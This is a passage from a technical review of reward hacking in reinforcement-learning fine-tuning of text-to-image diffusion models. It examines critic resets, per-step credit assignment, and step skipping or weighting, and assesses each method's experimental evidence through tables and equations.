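| Critic | All | More hacking, but less than with the dormant neurons alone |
| Critic | Active (TDPO-R) | Less hacking |
| Image model, LoRA layers | Dormant | No clear difference |
| Image model, LoRA layers | Active | The reward barely improves |

TDPO-R resets the critic's active neurons every ten epochs, and it also reduced hacking more than a KL penalty did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that dormant neurons act as regularization against hacking and that primacy bias resides in the active ones. They present this as a surprising reversal of Sokar and colleagues' earlier finding. The two results need not conflict, though, because Sokar and colleagues measured an agent's game score, which corresponds to the proxy reward, while Zhang and colleagues measured a different reward.

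### Other explanations for the reset result

Zhang and colleagues set the critic's activation threshold at zero, so a neuron counts as active if it responds at all to any of the images used for scoring. TDPO-R therefore erases essentially everything the critic has learned. It does not pick out neurons that overfitted to the first epochs, and the activation score does not show when a neuron's learning took place.

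If dormant neurons protect against hacking, it must be because they leave the critic with fewer working neurons. The critic normally uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. A unit that outputs zero for every image contributes nothing to the prediction and receives no gradient. Sokar and colleagues removed dormant neurons from their agents without affecting performance.

That suggests a simpler explanation, that a smaller critic leads to less hacking. Resetting the active neurons significantly raised the dormant share, so TDPO-R's critic uses fewer neurons as training goes on. Resetting the dormant neurons made them active again and produced the most hacking. Training TDPO with a smaller critic from the start, without any resets, would test this explanation. It is less clear why a smaller critic would help, but a weaker predictor makes the updates noisier, which might keep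 the image model from exploiting small quirks in the reward.

Resetting the whole critic increased the hacking. If primacy bias were the cause, a full reset should have reduced it, because that is the most thorough way to remove the effects of early training. Zhang and colleagues can reply that a full reset also destroys the protection from dormant neurons, and that without a replay buffer the critic has no stored data to relearn from. But their explanation then depends on two opposing effects, which the experiment doesn't measure separately.

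A variant in the appendix makes the reply harder to accept. Zhang and colleagues replaced the critic's ReLU units with leaky ReLU units, which output a small negative number instead of zero. Almost no neuron then has a score of exactly zero, so unless they also raised the threshold, there would have been no dormant neurons to protect and each reset would have erased the entire critic. Yet this variant scored better than standard TDPO-R on PickScore. This is only one result on one held-out score, but it is evidence against dormant neurons being the source of the benefit.

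Zhang and colleagues compared the resets only in runs trained on the aesthetic score, and they list a single random seed for every method. The ranking may be right, but it would be much more convincing if it held across several seeds and with a different training reward.

Even if the critic has primacy bias, the result doesn't show which denoising steps drive the hacking. The same critic neurons process noisy images from all 50 steps, so resetting them changes the training signal throughout the chain. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the temporal reward or the images changed at individual steps.

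The evidence for primacy bias in the image model itself is weak. Its LoRA layers had almost no dormant neurons, and resetting the active ones made the model forget what it had learned. This is unsurprising because training changes only the LoRA weights, so without a replay buffer a full reset means starting again. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a buffer in future work. One could also repeat the heavy-priming experiment with an image model, training it for many updates on its first batch of images and then continuing normally. If primacy bias drives hacking, the primed model should have lower held-out scores than an ordinary one at the same proxy reward, even after many epochs of fresh images.

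Reward hacking also occurs in methods without a critic, such as DRaFT, AlignProp, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. Zhang and colleagues describe primacy bias as a more specific issue within TDPO, so it can't be a general explanation for reward hacking in diffusion models.

The usual timing of the damage also weighs somewhat against primacy bias as a general explanation. In DRaFT's aesthetic runs and the video run on VideoAlign, the results improved before they got worse. If overfitting to the first images were the main problem, we would expect early checkpoints to show the fault already, although a fault in the critic could take time to affect the images.

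No one appears to have published a replication of the reset experiments, and no later method seems to have adopted the reset. Zhang and colleagues released their code, with settings for all three training rewards, so a group with eight large graphics processors should be able to repeat the experiments. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) cites TDPO-R, alongside GRPO-Guard, as a way to limit overoptimization, but only as related work. SDPO gets its per-step rewards without training a critic, so it has no critic to reset. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* trains a critic on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, so its experiments would be a natural setting for testing the reset on newer models.

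## Does giving every step the same final reward cause hacking?

Most policy-gradient methods, including Flow-GRPO, copy the finished image's score to every denoising step, and *Explore or Converge?* attributes reward hacking to this repetition. If one step spoils the composition and later steps repair it, the image still scores well, and training makes the harmful step more likely along with the helpful ones. TDPO's critic was an early attempt to give each step its own training signal. Several recent methods also use separate signals and raise the proxy reward faster, but the evidence that they hack less is mixed.

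### Crediting each step with its gain

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, from March 2026, introduced Stepwise-Flow-GRPO. One round of training goes like this:

1. Generate a group of images for one prompt, all from the same starting noise, adding fresh randomness at each step.
2. Take the noisy image at every step and finish it quickly with five deterministic steps. This gives a clean image for each point in the chain, a little sharper than the one-step prediction.
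3. Score each of these clean images with the reward model. Call the score $r_t$.
4. Credit the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ with its gain, $g_t = r_{t-1} - r_t$.
5. Subtract the mean gain and divide by the standard deviation, both taken over all steps of all images in the group, and use the result as the advantage in an ordinary GRPO update.

Scores do not rise steadily along a chain. In one pair of chains for the same prompt, the first chain's PickScore dipped at $t = 0.86$ and recovered, while the second's dropped sharply at $t = 0.71$. The curves crossed several times, yet both images finished at about 0.90. With a shared final reward, every step in both chains gets almost the same reward, including the steps where the score dropped.

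The gains along a chain add up to $r_0 - r_T$, the final score minus the starting score. The images in a group share their starting noise, so $r_T is the same for all of them, and total gain ranks them in the same order as final score. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO therefore only changes how credit is divided among the steps of each chain.

### A three-step example

The scores below are invented. Two images for one prompt start from the same noise and reach their final scores in three steps. A quick completion of that starting noise scores 0.50.

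| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, score after the step | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Image A, gain | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| Image A, advantage from the final score | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Image A, advantage from the gains | +0.86 | −1.40 | +1.19 |
| Image B, score after the step | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Image B, gain | −0.05 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Image B, advantage from the final score | −1 | −1 | −1 |
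| Image B, advantage from the gains | −0.75 | +0.86 | −0.75 |

Image A's final score is 0.80 and B's is 0.60, so a shared reward reinforces all of A's steps and discourages all of B's. This is wrong for the second step of both images, because A's second step lowered its score by 0.15 and B's raised its score by 0.20. Computing the advantages from the gains corrects both errors.

### A copied score is noisy, but not biased

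The mistakes in the example largely cancel over many images. Let $V(x)$ be the average final score of all the images that the random sampler could still produce from a noisy image $x$. Leaving aside clipping and the division by the group's standard deviation, the average update for step $t$ under a shared reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(V(x_{t-1}) - V(x_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\big]$$

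Averaging over everything that happens after step $t$ replaces $R(x_0)$ with $V(x_{t-1})$. Subtracting $V(x_t)$ then leaves the average update unchanged, for the same reason that TDPO's critic did. The right-hand side is the update that a perfectly measured gain would give.

So the copied score pushes each step in the correct average direction for the proxy. If moves like A's second step usually lower the score by 0.15, images containing them finish 0.15 lower on average, so a shared reward eventually discourages them too. This takes more images than scoring each step separately, and groups are small (24 images in Flow-GRPO). That is consistent with Stepwise-Flow-GRPO needing two to three times fewer training iterations to reach a given reward.

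It is less clear why per-step credit should reduce hacking. Noisy updates might damage images in ways the proxy doesn't measure, in which case cleaner credit would help. But a step that adds garish colour and raises PickScore by 0.1 still earns a gain of 0.1, because per-step credit assigns the proxy reward to steps more accurately without correcting errors in the proxy itself.

### How DenseGRPO estimates the reward of a step

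Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026) published the same idea in *DenseGRPO* in January, two months before Stepwise-Flow-GRPO. They also credit a step with $R_{t-1} - R_t$, but they prefer to finish denoising each noisy image by running all its remaining steps deterministically before scoring it. They normalize the gains separately at each step, so each step is compared only with the same step in other images.

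If the sampler took step $t$ deterministically too, finishing from $x_t$ and finishing from $x_{t-1}$ would give the same image, so the gain would be zero. The gain therefore measures how the random part of the step changed the final score.

At the standard noise strength of 0.7, nearly every image Deng and colleagues sampled had a negative gain at the second-to-last step, because noise added that late leaves the model almost no time to remove it. After normalization, the least harmful of these steps count as above average, so training reinforces them even though they made the image worse. Lowering the strength to 0.5 balanced positive and negative gains at this step but reduced the variation among images at other steps. They therefore set the strength for each step before training begins, raising it by 0.01 while positive and negative gains are about equally common and lowering it otherwise.

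Deng and colleagues compared DenseGRPO with CoCA, an earlier method that splits the final reward among the steps in proportion to how similar their latents are. They point out that CoCA still bases every step's credit on the outcome of the whole chain. It can change how strongly a step is reinforced, but it can't show that a step in a good image did harm. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, Flow-GRPO reached 23.31, their adaptation of CoCA 23.63 and DenseGRPO 24.64.

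### Three stages with three objectives

*Explore or Converge?* (August 2026) argues that repeating one reward over consecutive steps lets the model find shortcuts that raise the score without improving the image. Its method, Stage-Guided Per-Step Optimization (SGPO), changes what each part of the denoising chain optimizes. The early stage ends when the signal-to-noise ratio levels off, and the middle stage ends when the CLIP-measured match between the predicted clean image and the prompt stops changing erratically from step to step. The signal-to-noise ratio, as usually defined, depends only on the noise schedule, so probably only the second boundary adapts to the images.

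| Stage | Reward for a step | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early | $\lambda_t \lVert x_t - x_T \rVert^2$ | Leave the starting noise $x_T$ quickly |
| Middle | $r(x_0, c) + \Delta\mathcal{E}(t)\,\lVert \hat{x}_0(x_t) - \hat{x}_0(x_{t-1}) \rVert^2$ | Raise the proxy and explore |
| Late | $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{x}_0(x_t) - x_0^{\text{pre}} \rVert^2$ | Stay close to the original model's image $x_0^{\text{pre}}$ |

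Here $\lambda_t$ grows with the signal-to-noise ratio, and $\Delta\mathcal{E}(t)$ is the latest change in the CLIP match between the predicted image and the prompt. In the middle stage, the second term rewards a large change to the predicted image if the match improved and penalizes it if the match got worse.

The justification is that the range of images a noisy latent could become shrinks as sampling proceeds. The proof assumes Gaussian data, and with unit variance the remaining uncertainty is $1 - \bar\alpha_t$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of signal in the noisy image's variance. At high noise, the final score therefore says little about what one step did. At low noise, SGPO predicts that further reward training would mostly overfit details. Only the high-noise argument, which is about noisy credit, has much to do with giving every step the same final reward, since the low-noise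 argument is about which steps are dangerous to train.

The test of hacking is better designed than most. SGPO, built on top of DDPO, and its competitors fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 until the aesthetic score was close to 6.0, and the comparison then used twelve other measures. These are six of the eight models and five of the twelve:

| Model | Aesthetic score (proxy) | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | FID | Variety (LPIPS) |
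|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 95.15 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 21.12 | 0.793 | 0.271 | 63.31 | 0.643 |
| DenseReward | 6.011 | 21.41 | 0.723 | 0.273 | 74.25 | 0.548 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 101.4 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 49.36 | 0.653 |

SGPO was first or second among the fine-tuned models on all twelve measures. It gained slightly less aesthetic score than DDPO (0.45 against 0.49), which tilts that comparison a little in its favour, but DPOK also gained 0.45 and did worse than SGPO on every measure in the table. The method as a whole seems to hack less at equal proxy gain.

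Some results in the same table don't fit the explanation well, though. TDPO and DenseReward also give different steps different signals, but they had the lowest variety and the lowest ImageReward scores. Zhang and colleagues had found that TDPO hacked less than DDPO, so the two evaluations disagree about that method. SGPO still gives every step in its middle stage the same final reward, and its late stage pulls images towards the original model's, much as a KL penalty does. The table gives no FID for the original model, presumably because its images served as the reference. If so, the late stage optimizes something close to FID directly.

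An ablation trained on PickScore helps separate the effects of the method's components. The aesthetic score, now a held-out measure, was 5.310 for the baseline and 5.808 for the full method. Applying the exploration reward at every stage, instead of using different rewards for different stages, already gave 5.674, about 73% of the improvement. The middle-stage reward alone gave 5.732. Adding the early and late rewards mostly saved time, and the full method reached a PickScore of 22.2 in 6.59 hours, compared with 10.41 for the baseline. A better test of whether repeating the final reward causes hacking would copy that reward to every step as usual and add only the late-stage pull towards the original model. If that run kept its held-out scores, repetition would not be the cause.

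People also compared images from SGPO, after training on PickScore, with images from four alternatives: the original FLUX and SDXL, FLUX fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO, and SDXL fine-tuned with DDPO. SGPO had a high win rate against all four, which supports the method, although it's unclear from pairwise votes which of its three rewards people were responding to.

### Held-out scores under per-step rewards

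Most of the evidence for Stepwise-Flow-GRPO is its score on the proxy reward used in training. It reached a higher final reward than Flow-GRPO in three of four settings and took 20–40% less training time, even though each iteration took longer. When the reward was 80% spelling accuracy and 20% PickScore, Flow-GRPO's training diverged after about 500 steps, while the stepwise version kept improving. The only held-out check used GenEval to score models trained on PickScore. With the usual prompt guidance, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.71, Flow-GRPO 0.68 and the original model 0.63. Without guidance, both fine-tuned models scored 0.60. Stepwise rewards therefore did no worse than a shared reward on this check, and perhaps slightly better, but it included no human ratings or measure of variety. In a longer run with GenEval as the training reward, *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching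 Models* reports 0.87 against 0.72 for Flow-GRPO, but GenEval was the proxy in that run, and Flow-GRPO has reached 0.95 elsewhere.

Two related methods allow a broader comparison. TP-GRPO, from *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses the same gain as DenseGRPO except at turning points, where the score switches direction to match the overall trend of the chain. A step at a turning point receives the whole change in score from there to the finished image. VGPO, from *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), scores the one-step predicted image after every step and credits each step with a discounted sum of the scores that follow. VGPO has a second component, but an ablation tested the per-step reward alone.

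Each cell below gives the score under Flow-GRPO's shared reward, then under the per-step reward. All runs fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DeQA is a learned score of image quality. The TP-GRPO row uses that method's stricter definition of a turning point.

| Method and training reward | Proxy | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
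| DenseGRPO, GenEval | 0.95 → 0.97 | 5.25 → 5.33 | 4.01 → 3.83 | 1.03 → 1.02 | 22.37 → 22.28 | 3.18 → 3.03 |
| DenseGRPO, text rendering | 0.92 → 0.95 | 5.32 → 5.31 | 4.06 → 4.02 | 0.95 → 0.91 | 22.44 → 22.44 | 3.17 → 3.12 |
| TP-GRPO, GenEval | 0.967 → 0.973 | 5.22 → 5.25 | 3.86 → 3.98 | 0.88 → 0.87 | 22.20 → 22.20 | 3.46 → 3.49 |
| TP-GRPO, text rendering | 0.958 → 0.965 | 5.09 → 5.11 | 3.46 → 3.48 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 21.91 → 22.06 | 3.09 → 3.26 |
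| VGPO's per-step reward, text rendering | 0.93 → 0.94 | 5.13 → 5.10 | 3.66 → 3.86 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 21.79 → 21.98 | 2.82 → 2.92 |

The proxy rose in every row. Most of DenseGRPO's held-out scores fell, while most of TP-GRPO's rose or stayed level and four of VGPO's five rose. DenseGRPO and TP-GRPO compute nearly the same gain, so the gain alone can't explain why their held-out results differ. DenseGRPO's recalibrated noise may be part of the reason, since its models also drifted slightly further from the original than Flow-GRPO's. TP-GRPO's advantage depends on how it defines a turning point. With the looser definition, its text-rendering model fell below Flow-GRPO on DeQA (3.25) and ImageReward (0.64).

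Deng and colleagues describe their result as slight reward hacking in some tasks. They suggest that a more precise per-step signal can make the model more likely to overfit the reward, which is nearly the opposite of the claim in *Explore or Converge?*. Training on PickScore went better, with aesthetic score and ImageReward rising well above Flow-GRPO's. However, DeQA fell from 4.22 to 4.06, about the original model's score.

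Tong and colleagues also ran the branching part of TempFlow-GRPO, which tries several random versions of a single step, finishes each deterministically, and uses the final scores as that step's reward. This signal is also per-step, and it led to more hacking than the shared reward. On text rendering, the proxy rose from 0.958 to 0.969 while DeQA fell from 3.46 to 2.76. On GenEval, PickScore fell from 22.20 to 21.51, below the original model's 21.95.

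The most telling evidence comes from the second component of VGPO, which changes how the advantage is computed. Its formula simplifies to the usual normalized advantage plus a constant times the reward, so training keeps a signal when all the images in a group score alike. This component does not assign credit to individual steps, so when Shao and colleagues tested it alone, every step presumably still received the same final reward. In that text-rendering run, without a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO lowered ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.58. ImageReward was 0.73 with only the per-step reward added and 0.86 with only the changed advantage. PickScore showed the same order. So a model could keep most of its held-out quality even when the final reward was copied to every step. Shao and colleagues also credit the changed advantage, not the per-step reward, with reducing hacking.

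These comparisons of DenseGRPO, TP-GRPO and VGPO include no measure of variety.

### Can a reward model score an unfinished image?

All of these methods need to score unfinished images, which ordinary reward models do unreliably, and the best way to do it is disputed. In Deng and colleagues' ablation, scoring the one-step prediction did worse than Flow-GRPO's shared reward, and more completion steps did better. The extra steps increased the compute for 20 training steps from 11 GPU hours to 19. The evidence on Stepwise-Flow-GRPO is inconsistent. In the main text, one to three completion steps give noisy scores that degrade training, but in the appendix, two, five and eight steps give similar results. VGPO uses one-step predictions and still beat the shared reward. This may work because VGPO adds up the scores from many steps, whereas DenseGRPO subtracts one score from another, and the difference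 between two rough estimates can be mostly error.

In another invented example, a noisy image could become either a red car or a blue car, each scoring 0.8. The one-step prediction averages them into a purple smear that scores 0.3. The next step makes the car red and raises the score to 0.8, so it is credited with a gain of 0.5 even though the expected final score never changed. A full completion avoids this error because it produces a single car to score.

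Something similar may inflate the gains in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, where the average gain is largest at high noise and shrinks towards the end. The paper attributes most of the improvement to early decisions about composition. But five completion steps have to cover the whole chain at the start and only a small part of it near the end, so the estimates also get sharper as sampling proceeds. Some of the early gain could come from the reward model responding to a clearer image.

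Training each step on its own gain could allow a new kind of hacking at high noise. Reward models tend to overrate smooth images, as Shen and colleagues noted, and blurry completions are smooth. Suppose the reward model overrates a blurry completion by 0.1. The gain for the step that produced it is 0.1 too high, and the gain for the next step, which sharpens the image, is 0.1 too low. These errors cancel in the sum over the chain, but the high-noise step is still trained on its inflated gain, so the model could learn layouts that score well when blurry.

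Stepwise-Flow-GRPO tries to address part of this problem by rewarding gains instead of raw scores, so that training doesn't optimize the intermediate images themselves. It also cites a theorem that maximizing each gain separately is nearly optimal if scores never fall along the chain and gains diminish. Its own score curves dip, so the first condition fails. TP-GRPO's turning points and VGPO's discounted sums both give a step some credit for what happens later, which should weaken the incentive to make early images look good.

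Deng and colleagues checked their estimates and found that the scores of the completed images were close to the final scores, and that the images ranked in the same order at every step. This is hard to reconcile with the crossing curves in Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, but the starting noise may explain the difference. In DenseGRPO's calibration procedure, each image starts from its own noise, which already determines much of its score. Images that share their starting noise begin with identical scores, which can only diverge during denoising. A stricter check would finish the same noisy image many times with random sampling, average the final scores, and compare that average with the estimate at each noise level.

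Yue, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Step*, try to avoid the problem by changing how the model generates images. Their model predicts the clean image in one step, adds back a lower level of noise, and predicts again. Each prediction after the first can be scored as an image and is also the starting point for the next. The first gets no reward because the model has not yet taken a random step. They designed the method for models that sample in four to eight steps. The early predictions still come from high noise, so the same question about the reward model applies to them.

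## Does skipping, reweighting or constraining steps reduce hacking?

Per-step rewards change what each denoising step learns from. Other methods keep the reward the same and change how much each step learns, by skipping steps, weighting them unequally, or penalizing some more for departing from the original model. Several of these methods keep more variety at the same proxy reward, but they differ on whether to restrict the early or late steps, and almost none of their experiments changes only one of these at a time.

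### Dropping both ends of the chain

In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that policy-gradient training does harm at both the high-noise and low-noise ends of denoising, for much the same reasons that *Explore or Converge?* gives for SGPO. They argue that the final score is a poor guide at high noise, and that further training at low noise mostly overfits small details. Their method, AdaScope, updates the model only on a window of steps in between and can be added to existing algorithms such as DDPO.

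Two curves set the window. At each step, AdaScope takes the predicted clean image and computes its CLIP match to the prompt, $f$, and its reward, $g$. The gains from one step are

$$\Delta S_t = f(x_{t-1}) - f(x_t), \qquad \Delta P_t = g(x_{t-1}) - g(x_t)$$

Training begins at the first step where $\Delta S_t$ stops fluctuating and ends at the first step where $\Delta P_t$ does. (The formulas define both points with a limit as the gap between steps shrinks to zero. In a chain with a finite number of steps, this must mean a small threshold.)

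The stopping rule doesn't quite match its justification. If the reward of the predicted clean image climbs through 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, the gain is 0.05 each time. Because the gain has stopped fluctuating, the rule would end training while the reward is still rising. A flat score along the chain would also be weak evidence of saturation, because training might still teach the later steps to add reward even if they add none in the current model. Clark and colleagues, for example, raised HPSv2 a good deal by training through the last step alone.

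AdaScope's training window ran on average from step 5.3 to step 31.8, counting from pure noise. Each trained step takes about 0.091 minutes per batch and ordinary DDPO takes 4.55 minutes, so the whole chain must have 50 steps. AdaScope therefore leaves out roughly the first 5 steps and the last 18, at the low-noise end.

SGPO and AdaScope use almost the same CLIP signal to make opposite decisions. When the image's match to the prompt stabilizes, AdaScope begins training, whereas SGPO stops optimizing for the reward and starts pulling images back towards those of the original model. Both methods did well in their own tests, so exactly what the signal means may matter less than either explanation implies.

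Yan and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, based on how strongly the noisy images at neighbouring steps correlate. If the data are Gaussian with unit variance, their formula simplifies to a ratio of signal weights:

$$\text{Corr}(x_t, x_{t+\tau}) = \frac{\alpha_{t+\tau}}{\alpha_t}$$

Near pure noise, a step that raises the signal weight from 0.08 to 0.09 gives a correlation of 0.89. Near the end, a step from 0.98 to 0.99 gives 0.99. So the last steps change the image very little, which fits what is otherwise known about the chain. But the formula doesn't include reward or training, so it can't show that training on those steps causes overfitting.

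### What AdaScope gained at equal proxy reward

The main experiment is well designed because it compares models at the same proxy score. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on simple animal prompts until PickScore reached 22 or, in separate runs, until the aesthetic score reached 7. They used DDPO, DPOK, TDPO and D3PO (which learns from preferences between images), each with and without AdaScope. In the table, variety is the LPIPS distance between images, and each cell gives the score without AdaScope, then with it.

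| Algorithm | ImageReward, at PickScore 22 | Aesthetic score, at PickScore 22 | Variety, at PickScore 22 | ImageReward, at aesthetic 7 | PickScore, at aesthetic 7 | Variety, at aesthetic 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 0.99 → 1.03 | 6.24 → 6.25 | 0.624 → 0.679 | 0.97 → 1.03 | 21.4 → 21.7 | 0.581 → 0.672 |
| DPOK | 0.92 → 0.93 | 6.14 → 6.09 | 0.639 → 0.651 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 21.5 → 21.5 | 0.623 → 0.674 |
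| D3PO | 0.81 → 0.85 | 5.76 → 5.89 | 0.599 → 0.647 | 0.89 → 0.76 | 21.7 → 21.6 | 0.620 → 0.665 |
| TDPO | 0.16 → 0.67 | 5.54 → 5.62 | 0.529 → 0.624 | −0.47 → 0.07 | 21.3 → 21.6 | 0.412 → 0.604 |

Variety rose in all eight comparisons. ImageReward rose in seven, though often by too little to mean much. The largest improvements came with TDPO, which had more room to improve because its ImageReward was by far the lowest of the four algorithms.

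DDPO took 13.2 hours to bring PickScore to 22, and DDPO with AdaScope took 5.4. Dividing by the time per batch gives about 174 batches for DDPO and 122 with AdaScope. Training on about half of the denoising steps therefore raised PickScore more per batch, which suggests that updates at the two ends of the chain were adding noise or moving the model in other directions.

The supplement to *Do Less, Achieve More* adds a comparison on more varied prompts, with PickScore as the training reward. DDPO with AdaScope and plain TDPO reached nearly the same PickScore (23.01 and 22.94). AdaScope had higher ImageReward (0.542 against 0.504), higher variety (0.652 against 0.635) and much lower FID (85.4 against 128.7), but TDPO matched the prompts better, with a CLIP score of 0.265 against 0.243. Plain DDPO gained only about half as much PickScore as AdaScope, yet had worse FID (147.5) and lower variety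 (0.629), so a smaller gain in the training reward can't explain AdaScope's advantage over plain DDPO.

People and ChatGPT also rated images from the fine-tuned models on structure, aesthetic appeal, fine detail, match to the prompt's meaning and responsiveness to the prompt. Yan and colleagues report that AdaScope did best, but they show the ratings only in a chart and don't say in the text how many people took part. The ratings didn't cover variety, where the automatic measures show the clearest gain.

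### The missing test of the low-noise cut

The results support AdaScope as a whole, but they don't show which cut does the work. The ablation compares the adaptive window with fixed ones:

| Variant | First trained step | Last trained step |
|---|---|---|
| AdaScope | 5.3 on average | 31.8 on average |
| Fixed window | 5 | 32 |
| Varying start | 0 to 10 | 35 |
| Varying end | 5 | 30 to 40 |

Every variant leaves out at least the last ten steps, and no run goes from step 5 to step 50, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the low-noise cut. The variants that start at step 0 do isolate the effect of the high-noise cut, but only on training reward, because the ablation doesn't report variety or held-out quality. The fixed window scored lower than the adaptive one despite having nearly the same average endpoints, which suggests that the best window differs from prompt to prompt.

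Four runs would separate the effects of the two cuts: no cut, the high-noise cut alone, the low-noise cut alone, and both. Comparing the runs at equal PickScore would show which cut preserves variety. Based on the earlier results, I expect the high-noise cut to matter more for composition and the low-noise cut more for colour and texture, but this is uncertain because the steps share weights.

### Training the low-noise steps first

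If the low-noise steps were the main source of hacking, a method that trains them first and longest should do badly. Hu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Better Alignment* (2025), built such a method for a different reason. They think the final score is too distant a signal for the high-noise steps, so the model should master the end of the chain before it moves back towards the noise. Their method, B2-DiffuRL, combines two ideas:

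1. Backward progressive training updates only the last steps at first. The chain has 20 steps, and training begins with the last 14 and gradually extends to all 20.
2. Branch-based sampling generates one noisy image up to the start of the trained interval and then finishes it three times with different random noise. Training uses only the best and worst of the three results.

Branching assigns credit more accurately because images from one branch share everything that happened before the trained interval, so any difference in their scores must come from the steps in the interval. To see how often such differences arise, Hu and colleagues looked for branches from the original model that contained both a well-aligned and a poorly aligned image. They found both in 66.4% of branches that split at pure noise, 43.0% of those that split with 14 steps left, and 8.2% of those that split with two steps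 left. Much of the match to the prompt is therefore still undecided after the first six steps, but very little is by the last two.

B2-DiffuRL measured variety but did not fully test for reward hacking. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts such as "a fox riding a bike", using CLIPScore or BERTScore as the reward. (For BERTScore, a vision-language model describes the image, and the description is compared with the prompt.) They evaluated the models on the same two scores, including on new prompts, and reported no held-out measure of image quality. More than 80 people chose among images from the original model, DDPO and B2-DiffuRL, and they preferred B2-DiffuRL's 90%, 69% and 79% of the time on three kinds of prompt. They were asked only which image fitted the prompt best, so a glossy or distorted image could still have won.

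For variety, they used the Inception Score, which is higher when a set of images spans more distinct kinds. Their ablation on animal prompts separates the order of training from the branching:

| Model | Inception Score, trained on CLIPScore | Inception Score, trained on BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3179 | 1.3179 |
| DDPO | 1.2886 | 1.2842 |
| Backward order only | 1.2926 | 1.3014 |
| Backward order and branching | 1.3127 | 1.3112 |

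The backward order alone prevented 14% of DDPO's loss of variety under CLIPScore and 51% under BERTScore. Adding branches brought the total to about 80% under both. The full method also reached a higher training reward than DDPO, so it didn't keep its variety by learning less.

DDPO's images had lost variety. It drew every animal prompt as a cartoon, and its backgrounds on the other prompts tended towards a single colour. Hu and colleagues suggest that cartoons score well because pictures of animals doing household chores are usually cartoons. Ordinary training compares cartoons with photographs, so the model learns to prefer cartoons. Branches from one half-finished image tend to share a style, so comparing them doesn't teach the model to prefer one style over another. HRF may preserve variety for the same reason, since its noisy copies also come from one image.

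B2-DiffuRL trains the last denoising steps in every round and still loses less variety than DDPO, whereas AdaScope skips those steps altogether. Both methods train the noisiest steps less than DDPO does. AdaScope skips about the first tenth of the chain, and B2-DiffuRL reaches the first steps only towards the end of training. This fits the view that updates at high noise reduce variety, but the backward order has a small effect under CLIPScore, which suggests that how the images are compared matters more.

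### Giving more weight to the high-noise steps

*Selective Timestep Weighting and Advantage-Based Replay for Sample-Efficient Diffusion RLHF*, an anonymous workshop submission, proposes nearly the reverse. It keeps all the steps but multiplies each step's loss by a weight. Suppose each step contributes a random amount to the final advantage, with variance $\sigma_t^2$. Given only the total, the best guess for one step's share is proportional to its variance:

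$$w(t) \propto \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sum_s \sigma_s^2}$$

A step that hardly affects the result should receive little credit. Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of a step's contribution and is unrelated to the noise weights. Computing these variances during training would be too slow, so the method approximates each one by the squared change that its step makes to the latent. This gives the high-noise steps the most weight.

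The supporting measurement is weaker evidence than it appears. The submission estimates the variance by denoising to step $t$, branching into several chains, and measuring how much their final rewards differ. Unless the branches differ only at step $t$, the estimate also includes the randomness of every later step, so it has to shrink as sampling proceeds, regardless of how much each step contributes. The difference between neighbouring estimates would better measure one step's contribution.

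The training results favour the high-noise steps, at least for speed. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and five rewards, weights centred on the early steps raised the reward fastest, followed by weights centred on the middle steps and then the final steps. The full method, which also reuses past images with unusually high or low scores, needed up to six times fewer reward evaluations than the baselines.

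Despite this speed, reward hacking still produced over-optimized images later in training, which the submission describes as common to all methods of this kind. After the same number of reward evaluations, CLIP score, the only held-out measure, was higher than DDPO's under three of the five rewards and slightly lower under the other two. Image variety could have fallen considerably without affecting any of these numbers.

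### A separate schedule for each reward

AdaScope chooses its window per prompt, and the weighting scheme above uses the same rule for every reward. *ReCAST* instead asks when each reward's feedback becomes useful, and trains on several rewards at once. A matrix $W$ holds the weight of reward $i$ at step $t$, and the reward used at that step is

$$r_t = \sum_i T\, W_{i,t}\, r_i, \qquad \sum_t W_{i,t} = \lambda_i, \qquad \sum_i W_{i,t} = \frac{1}{T}$$

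The first constraint gives each reward the overall weight $\lambda_i$ that the developer chose. The second gives every step the same total weight. ReCAST therefore never weights one end of the denoising chain more heavily than the other, and changes only how much each reward counts at each step.

The schedule depends on how much each step decides a reward. The procedure for estimating this is:

1. Ask a stronger image generator, GPT Image 1.5, for eight images for each of 80 prompts.
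2. Add noise to each image, up to the level of step $t$.
3. Let Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model to be fine-tuned, finish each noisy image 16 times, and average the reward.
4. Compare the averages for neighbouring noise levels.

With the setting used in training, the gain for a step reduces to

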